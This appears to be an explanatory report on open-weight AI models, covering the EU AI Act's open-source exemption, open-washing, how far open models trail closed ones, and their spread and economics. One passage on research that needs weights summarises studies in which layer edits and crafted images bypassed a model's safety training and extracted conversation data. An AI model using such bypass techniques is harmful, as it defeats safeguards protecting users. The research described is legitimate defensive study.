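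- Olmo 3 32B: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the threshold
- GLM-5: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴, about two-thirds
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold

These figures cover the main training run, and post-training adds to them. By the same estimate, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens reaches the threshold if it has about 56 billion active parameters. The largest open-weight models are therefore most likely to lose the exemption, whatever their licence.

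A provider whose model exceeds the computation threshold can argue that the model still lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that included a review of the threshold in the Commission's plans for 2026.

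#### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, did not change the open-source exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which incorporates the amendments, has the same wording as before, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks no change to it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the most significant change for most businesses was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

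Enforcement did change on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that wrongly relies on the exemption now risks a fine. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

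A separate exemption covers AI systems, the finished products that people build with models. The law firm Orrick's guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it excludes prohibited and high-risk systems. A free and open-source program that ranks job applicants would still have to follow the high-risk rules once those rules take effect.

### Open-washing

Critics accuse some companies of "open-washing" (a term modelled on "greenwashing"), which means calling a model open source to gain goodwill or lighter regulation without providing the openness the term implies. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 as the world's first open-source model of its size.

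People can use "open source" loosely without meaning to mislead. Mozilla warns readers that open weights are not the same as open source, yet it calls its report *The State of Open Source AI* and uses "open" in it for any model with downloadable weights. The Initiative's 2025 slides quote Meta's objection that there is no single definition. Meta had an interest in saying so, because its licence does not meet the Initiative's definition, but no law gives the Initiative control over the term.

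The accusation is more serious when the label hides a restriction that would affect someone's decision. A start-up that hears "open source" may assume it can sell its product to anyone, and discover the acceptable use policy only after building on the model. A public agency may assume outsiders can inspect the training data. Calling the model "open-weight" and naming its licence would avoid both misunderstandings.

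EU law reduces but does not remove the incentive to open-wash. A company cannot get the exemption just by calling its model open source, because the licence has to meet the conditions. But a company that releases weights under an MIT licence can qualify while keeping its code and data private, provided the model does not pose systemic risk. It must summarise the training content, but this makes up for only part of what it withholds.

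### Is "open source" a red herring?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open source a "red herring" in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which The Singju Post transcribed. Kantrowitz had asked whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with open ones once those became good enough. Amodei was answering a question about competition, as the head of a company that sells access to closed models.

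He argued that people can read a program's source code but can't see inside a model, even with its weights. Many programmers can build on each other's improvements to the same software, but he said that this "doesn't quite work in the same way" for models. Large models also aren't free, because someone has to pay to run them. Closed developers increasingly offer fine-tuning and other things that people want weights for. He said that when a rival releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the tasks that matter, and he didn't think it mattered that DeepSeek's was open.

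Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, summarised this as a claim that open-source AI development cannot exist at present. The transcript and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* both give a milder version. Nvidia, which profits when more companies run models on its chips, told Lichtenberg that thousands of start-ups and developers were making AI safer, and accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Nvidia was responding to his views on regulation and did not address his points about weights and hosting. In July 2026 Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

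Amodei is right that weights are not source code, and the Open Source Initiative agrees that models are not programmed the way software is. It concludes that open-source AI needs more than weights, and Ai2 has shown that a developer can publish the additional components. Amodei's argument is a good reason not to call DeepSeek-R1 open source, but it is much weaker for Olmo 3, whose training data researchers can search.

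The point about shared work is also partly right, because two fine-tuned versions of a model don't combine as easily as two corrections to a program. But developers do build on one another's releases. Z.ai adopted an attention mechanism from DeepSeek, and the developer of Motif 3 used Nvidia's datasets.

Hosting costs matter most for models that need a data centre, and much less for models that fit on a laptop. Even with a large model, customers who dislike one host's price or terms can move to another and keep the same model. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API do not have that option if the developer raises the price or retires the model they adapted.

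## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

An open-weight model's lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the open-weight model matching it. The calculation starts from the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a test as the open-weight model. The lag is the number of days from that date to the release of the weights, or to today.

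Raschka did this on 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index, a measure of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight field and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

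| Model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags don't rise or fall steadily, and five models are too few to establish a trend. Ergo's score of 323 put it 177 days behind on 3 December, because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June. People could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro when Ergo came out, so Ergo's lag shows how far behind American open-weight models were, rather than the best open-weight models available.

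These numbers are easy to misread. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) said Moonshot AI took 93 days to catch up, but 29 of those days came after the release. Even the remaining 64 days slightly overstate how long the company took, because it began selling access to the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

Lag measures how long ago closed models first had the capabilities that people can now download. It can't predict when an open-weight model will match the current leader, which in early December was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

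### Why the estimates differ

No single benchmark can track the lag for long, because models soon answer nearly all its questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In a typical calculation of this kind, a model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

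Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores from models run on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two benchmarks on the same scale, so a 2024 model can be compared with a 2026 model without running it on a 2026 benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of this type, and the research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

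Mozilla also estimated the lag by fitting trends to data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a spring 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks.

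| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day | 2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
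| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own tests | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's average tends to be higher than a release-day figure because it includes the weeks between releases, when the lag is growing. For example, if no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3 before Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, the lag would have risen from 95 days on 27 July to 195 just before 4 November, then dropped to 64. Over those 100 days it would have averaged 145 days, or nearly five months, although neither model was much more than three months behind at release.

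The gap in points also moves up and down. It was 6 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in April, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). According to a column on the Chinese news site DoNews, it had grown to 12 by October, after two quiet months for Chinese developers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were expected to cut it to 3.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag also depends on a lenient definition of a tie. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January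 2023 to October 2025.

Mozilla's figure depends on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model's time horizon is about 1.74 times (2^0.8) that of the best open-weight model. If the closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the open-weight model has one of just under seven.

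That fit may rest on little data about open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested by then was a November 2025 version of Kimi K2. Its time horizon was 58 minutes on an older version of the tests, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). They test each era's models on benchmarks from the time and reject using one set of benchmarks for the whole history. For the first era, they compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests such as mathematics word problems and short programming exercises. They find that in each new era, open models took half as long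 as in the previous era to catch up with the era's first closed model.

Catch-up time is different from the lag behind the current leader. By the time an open-weight model matches the closed model that began an era, closed developers may have released several better ones. Catch-up times could therefore halve while the lag stayed the same. Three eras also give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend.

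### What could bias the measurements

The estimates in the table differ most between public and private benchmarks. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Both are harder when only the tester has the questions. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

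A change to the Intelligence Index offers some evidence of this. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight "to prevent gaming". In late October it released version 5, in which 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leading closed model on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The greater weight on private tests may not explain the whole difference, because the company also made some tests harder and added one on scientific research.

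Other biases make the lag on private benchmarks look too long, so the figure of 8–10 months could be an overestimate. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosts instead of the developer's own API, and these hosts sometimes set the models up badly, which lowers their scores. Closed models' scores may also be too high on some private benchmarks because their developers had more access to the tests. *How far behind are open models* gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics test to which OpenAI had access.

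All these estimates leave out closed models that nobody outside the developer can use. Closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so open-weight models are further behind the best models that exist than behind the best ones on sale. This difference doesn't matter to a customer choosing between products, but it does to a government estimating how long it has between when a dangerous capability is first developed and when it becomes available to everyone.

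The gap between open and closed models could also be much smaller, or even reversed, if they were compared on a fixed budget. The Progress Index charts show each model at its highest-scoring setting, which can be expensive. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, which cost $10.04 per task. At low effort it cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

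### Where closed models have the largest lead

An average can hide large differences between tasks. These are results from October, from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Leading closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (1,000 expert-level questions) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
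| CritPt v2 hard subset (research-level physics) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other work in a command-line terminal. It scored 67%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis measured. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close in coding, because developers can train on large amounts of public code and use programs to check the answers automatically. Results on FrontierCode suggest a limit to this. The best open-weight model was 18 points behind on that test, which grades whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change.

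Closed models have also kept a clear lead in professional knowledge work. Mozilla reports that the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points higher than the open-weight Kimi K3 on GDPval-AA v2, which tests this kind of work. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, where Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

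Kimi K3 was also far behind the best closed models in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In cyber capabilities, open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a forecast in June 2026 that shows how much estimates of the lag depend on the choice of test. On the Intelligence Index, open-weight models' lag behind closed models had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. When he extended a line of best fit, it reached zero around 3 December 2026.

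Dborin did not take the result very seriously, and repeated the analysis on all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had data. He found that the average lag had stayed almost flat. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. With so little lag left in coding, further progress there could not keep reducing the average at the same rate.

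The lag had not reached zero by 3 December, when Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The forecast had looked more plausible in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead of it. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, on which the gap was again 12 points.

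### Will the gap last?

Lambert supports open models but expects them to stay behind. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he wrote that every four to six months a new release leads people to say that open models have nearly caught up, while the gap holds steady at about six months. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future.

He argues that the leading American companies have far more money for computing, data and research, and a better sense of which abilities matter, so by the time open-weight models can do a task well, closed models have moved on to more valuable ones. Benchmarks may not show this at first. In another issue of his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months, and says that testers get better at measuring a kind of ability the longer the industry concentrates on it.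 So open-weight models could look closest on older abilities just as closed developers begin to pull ahead on new ones.

Lambert says he expected the difference in resources to produce a wider gap. One explanation he considers is that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power trails by only that number.

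One argument that the gap will close is that developers can't keep their methods secret. Cloutier and colleagues argue that when a closed developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, others work out what it did and copy it, sometimes with the help of distillation (training on the closed model's outputs). If each round of copying is faster than the last, closed developers have less time to benefit from an advance. Some people also expect all models to approach a ceiling and become increasingly similar, but Lambert rejected that prediction in April.

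Mozilla's estimates also suggest that open-weight models are catching up, with their time horizon doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months. But like the forecast for 3 December, this extrapolates a trend, and the data on open-weight models is limited.

So far the evidence that a gap persists, as Lambert claims, is stronger than the evidence for his estimate of its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind at release on a broad index, whereas the private benchmarks earlier in the year suggested a lag of eight to ten months. If progress speeds up, a constant lag can mean a growing difference in ability. With closed models' time horizons doubling every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can.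 If time horizons doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

Lambert thinks open models could still take the lead if something fundamental changed, such as training becoming a hundred times cheaper or developers finding a way to combine parts of separately trained models. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because its companies publish their methods and build on one another's work.

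## Do open-weight models speed up AI development?

Developers who publish their weights often publish their methods too, and other developers build on both. Supporters say this speeds up AI development, which can mean three different things:

- the best models in the world improve sooner
- developers who are behind catch up sooner
- people and organisations start using AI sooner

A company that adapts a downloaded model for hospitals brings AI into use without making the best models better. There is good evidence that open weights help developers catch up, and a fair amount of evidence that they help AI spread. The evidence that they speed up progress in the best models is mostly indirect.

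### Progress at the frontier

Open releases could speed up frontier AI development if leading developers adopted the published methods, or if competition pushed them to improve their own models sooner.

DeepSeek's sparse attention shows how quickly a published method can spread. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. DeepSeek added an "indexer" that uses little compute to score the earlier tokens and passes on only the most relevant, such as 2,048 out of 128,000. This reportedly cut the cost of training on long texts and serving them by more than half. DeepSeek released the method in September 2025. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists the developers that adopted it or a variant of it, including Z.ai in February 2026, Alibaba and Tencent in August, and Moonshot AI in October.

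All of them publish their weights, so this is evidence that methods spread among open-weight developers. Closed developers may have borrowed the idea too, but they rarely describe their architectures, so outsiders can't tell.

Ding thinks sparse attention may actually be holding open-weight models back. The argument rests on a task in which a model must work out an address from information scattered through a text, then look up what is stored there. Ding proves that a two-layer model with full attention can do this perfectly, while a sparse model with too few layers does little better than guessing. But Ding also proves that a sparse model can do it perfectly if

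k^(L−1) > N

where k is the number of tokens selected, L is the number of layers and N is roughly the length of the text. With 2,048 tokens and only three layers, the left side is about 4.2 million, which is more than the million tokens GLM-5.2 accepts. GLM-5 has 80 layers. Training might still fail to find the solution, but the proof doesn't show that current models have this weakness. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention and had the shortest lag at release of the five models Raschka measured.

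The evidence for competitive pressure is that developers released products after rivals released open-weight models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, describes how American developers released open-weight models after DeepSeek-R1, and how closed developers responded to Kimi K3 with "rapid product releases". Özcan and colleagues describe a similar back-and-forth between DeepSeek and its closed rivals in 2025. Neither account shows that the closed developers released products sooner than they had planned, and they were also competing with one another. Even if a company launches a finished model early, it hasn't developed that model any faster.

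Competition from open-weight models could slow frontier development by making it less profitable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which narrowing the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations roughly doubles the pressure on every closed developer. Closed developers' AI models lose value faster, and the developers keep a smaller share of the benefits their work creates. They might respond by working faster or by investing less.

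Programming contests provide the closest thing to an experiment on openness. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 19 contests in which people submitted almost 46,000 solutions to hard computational problems. In the early contests, everyone could see and copy the leading solution immediately, but in later ones the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days. The open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden periods of the same length. In the later contests, records also came faster once the organisers revealed the solutions, even though records usually get harder to set as a contest goes on.

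Yin and Wang explain this by distinguishing small refinements from big leaps. People who can see the best solution can improve it one piece at a time, while everyone else has to refine something worse or attempt a leap past a solution they haven't seen. For the same reason, Yin and Wang predict that open AI development will produce frontier advances faster.

That prediction is plausible, but the contests differ from AI development. A contestant can change a few lines of code and resubmit, while testing an improvement to a large model may take thousands of chips. The result is also a count of records, regardless of their size, and many tiny improvements can be worth less than one large one. Most importantly, the contestants copied the best solution available, whereas open-weight models are usually months behind the best closed ones, so releasing them doesn't show anyone how the leading model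 works.

### Catching up from released weights

Developers who are behind benefit more directly, because they can start from released weights and skip the main training run. Taboga cites DeepSeek's estimate that the computing for R1's base model cost $5.576 million and a later estimate of about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model. By those figures, a company starting from the same base would avoid about 95% of the combined cost. The base model's cost excludes earlier research, and some analysts doubt DeepSeek's cost claims. The Stanford AI Index estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, cost about $170 million.

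GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can add to an existing base model. Z.ai released it on 14 August 2026, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), about two months after GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, so post-training accounts for all of these gains, which come from the *GLM-5.3* model card:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
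| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| AutomationBench (automating tasks) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| HLE with tools (expert-level questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo points) | 1,508 | 1,769 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA. Z.ai's newer model gained 261 points on that test, which means graders would prefer its work to the older model's about 82% of the time. The gain moved Z.ai from 235 points behind Claude Fable 5 to 26 points ahead.

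An outside company would have found this much harder, because Z.ai had the original base model, its own training data and its own graders. Caixin reports that Z.ai also "substantially scaled" post-training, which may have been expensive. GLM-5.3 is evidence that more post-training can greatly improve a finished base model, but not that anyone who downloads the model can do this cheaply.

Outsiders have had more success with small models and narrow subjects. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on a set of chemistry examples they had built. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other researchers trained Llama 2 further on medical articles and guidelines,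 which gave them a medical model without the expense of training one from scratch.

Yin and Wang also found that people who can't see the leading solution fall behind quickly. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder's chance of setting another record fell roughly as 1/ln(n) after n attempts, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/n. At those rates, between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the leader's chance halves and everyone else's falls to a hundredth of what it was. If AI worked the same way, closed developers would be pulling further ahead. Open models have instead stayed a few months behind, perhaps because their developers can learn from published research and from closed models' outputs.

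### How far open-weight models have spread

The most detailed figures on the use of open-weight models come from Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, who tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand want their data to encourage investment in open models. They found that total downloads grew sixfold in a year, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026:

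| Developer's home | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, almost half of the total. The table groups downloads by the developer's region, so it doesn't show where the users were.

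Derivatives, which are new models adapted from existing ones, followed the same pattern. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share based on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a large one once and serve it to millions of people. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The growth in downloads therefore mainly reflects the spread of small models.

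Lambert and Brand checked the trend against data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. This measures actual use, but only by OpenRouter's customers.

#### From trying a model to relying on it

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including half who used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in a working product, compared with 63% for closed models.

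That 12-point gap is between users of open models and users of closed ones. Of all the developers surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production (51% of 79%) and about 45% had a closed one (63% of 71%). Closed models were still ahead, but by much less than 12 points.

Mozilla blames the gap on poor tools for deploying open models rather than on the models themselves. Only 17% of developers named poor performance as a challenge, while 27% named infrastructure or computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. SlashData adds that more money doesn't seem to help. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, compared with 53% and 57% for open models.

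Large companies might have other reasons to prefer closed models. Mozilla notes that closed services come with security certifications and privacy terms as standard, which matter more to a bank than to a start-up. Better deployment tools would not fully replace these certifications and terms.

Open models were most popular in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, where 89% of the developers used them. Dunivin (2026) analysed 21 million articles for *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* and found a similar pattern in science. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using an open-weight one reached 44% in the first half of 2026. Chinese models drove the recent growth, while the shares of Llama and Mistral fell. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with at least one Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of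 papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Scientists therefore don't seem to choose these models mainly out of a commitment to openness. Language, price and local availability may matter more.

### Research that needs the weights

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open-weight models in their titles or abstracts. In 258 of them, the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. About 67% of these papers involved fine-tuning, 27% examining a model's internal workings, and 27% compressing a model to reduce the computing power it needs. In a comparison group of 137 papers that used closed models, the researchers did little except send prompts and study the replies. The sample shows the range of research that weights allow, but not how much of all AI research depends on them.

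Some of this work is about safety. In one study, researchers altered individual layers of a model to see how its answers to unethical questions changed. They found that a minor edit to a particular layer could produce unsafe answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance. A company that adapts a model for its own use could therefore accidentally weaken the model's safety training, and would need to test the model again.

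In another study, researchers used their access to a model's internals to design images that controlled its output, with a success rate above 80%. One image bypassed the model's safety training, and another made it reveal information from the conversation. This is a useful warning to anyone building a product that reads images from strangers, but attackers can use the same weights to design the same images.

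Researchers could do some of this work on closed models if the developers gave them deeper access. Miller and colleagues say companies have little incentive to provide it, because it could expose their intellectual property. Researchers don't need the most powerful models for most of this work, since the models in the sample mostly had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. But to study a dangerous ability, they need a model capable enough to have it.

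Research on open-weight models can also produce widely used methods. In 2021, researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model to a task with fewer resources by leaving most of its parameters unchanged. Other researchers have since cited their paper more than 4,000 times. The citations are good evidence that the paper influenced research, but not that leading developers built better models as a result.

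### Is faster development a good thing?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out benefits and risks of open weights without recommending a policy. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so people in poorer countries may be left out unless they can adapt models that others have trained. Open weights also let more people look for flaws, though they won't necessarily find them. But releases can't be reversed, and even if each one adds only a little risk, many of them can add a lot.

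Another objection is that open weights encourage developers to race. Suppose a closed developer plans to test a new model for three months, and a rival then gives away the weights of one that is nearly as good. The closed developer may now lose customers with every further week of testing, so it has a reason to stop early. If its competitors reason the same way, all of them test less than they would like. Earlier releases also give governments less time to write rules and defenders less time to prepare for new threats.

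The worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. The rapid releases after Kimi K3 fit the argument, but Taboga doesn't show that any company cut its testing short. Closed developers would race one another even without open weights. Open releases could make that race worse, but nobody knows by how much.

The racing argument applies mainly to models that compete with the best closed ones. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Publishing a model like that gives OpenAI or Anthropic no reason to hurry. Someone could therefore consistently support releasing small or older models while opposing the release of the most capable ones. The drawback is that a few companies would keep control of the strongest models for longer.

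### What would have happened without open releases?

Users have several good open-weight models to choose from, so if a single developer stopped releasing weights today, they would probably switch to another, and the decision would make little difference to how fast AI spreads. Meta's share of the open-model text that OpenRouter processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August as users moved to newer Chinese models, but total downloads of open-weight models kept growing.

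It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had released weights. Many users would probably have paid for closed models, as most of the developers in Mozilla's survey already do. The 29% who used only open models would have been the most likely to go without AI, but some of them would have switched too. Mozilla surveyed only developers who were already adding AI to their products, so its results can't show how many started because open weights were available.

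*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study who has to wait when a developer keeps its weights private. An actor without access may still get a similar AI model by developing or stealing one, through a leak, or from a foreign developer that publishes its own. The paper assumes that the waiting time is random and follows an exponential distribution, so the average wait is one divided by the rate at which the actor succeeds. For example, a rich laboratory with a rate of two per year would wait six months on average, while a small university with a rate of 0.2 per year would wait five years. With open weights, both could get the model immediately, though they might need time to put it to use.

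If those rates were realistic, withholding weights would hold back the university far more than the laboratory, so it would do more to slow the spread of AI than to stop a well-funded rival from catching up. But the rates in the example are invented, and the paper's model also assumes that actors don't learn from one another, though open-weight developers plainly do.

The paper leaves open the causal effects of real releases, including GLM-5.2's. To measure them, researchers would need developers to record their release decisions as they make them, which other models were available at the time, and how long users took to put the new model to use.

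## Do open-weight models threaten closed developers' businesses?

A closed developer has to recover its training costs from its customers. A company that hosts a downloaded model didn't pay for the training, so it can sell access for little more than the cost of running the chips. Taboga points out that once DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the cost of renting chips limited the price of using R1, because other hosts could undercut DeepSeek. If an open-weight model is almost as good as a closed one, its price also limits what the closed developer can charge. That developer could keep most of its customers and still earn too little to train its next model.

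Open-weight models can affect closed developers' prices even if customers don't switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" API prices in China since early 2025, including those charged by other developers.

### How much is a better model worth?

Suppose a company wants a model to do a routine task, and a member of staff has to step in whenever the model fails. All the numbers in this example are invented:

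| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $15 | $6 |
| Success rate | 90% | 70% |
| Average cost of failures, at $50 each | $5 | $15 |
| Total per task | $20 | $21 |

The open model's price is less than half the closed model's, but it works out slightly more expensive once failures are counted. It saves $9 per task but fails on an extra 20% of tasks, so it is cheaper overall only if each failure costs less than $9 ÷ 0.2 = $45.

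If each failure costs $50 to fix, the closed developer can charge up to $16 before the company would save money by switching. If the open model's success rate rose to 80%, that limit would fall to $11, even though the closed model would still succeed more often. At the open model's original success rate, the limit would be $7 for work where a failure costs $5 to fix, and $106 where it costs $500. A small gap in capability can therefore support a large gap in price, but mainly where mistakes are expensive.

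The company could also use both models. Suppose that software can check each result for free, as tests sometimes can for code, and that the closed model can do everything the open one can. The company tries the open model first and passes the 30% of tasks it fails to the closed model, which completes two-thirds of them. The average cost is $6 + (0.3 × $15) + (0.1 × $50) = $15.50, less than with either model alone. The closed developer still handles the hardest tasks, but its sales to this customer fall by 70%. Savings like these may help explain why half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds of model.

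### Prices in 2026

Taboga collected these prices for leading models in July 2026, along with the cost of running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on each of them:

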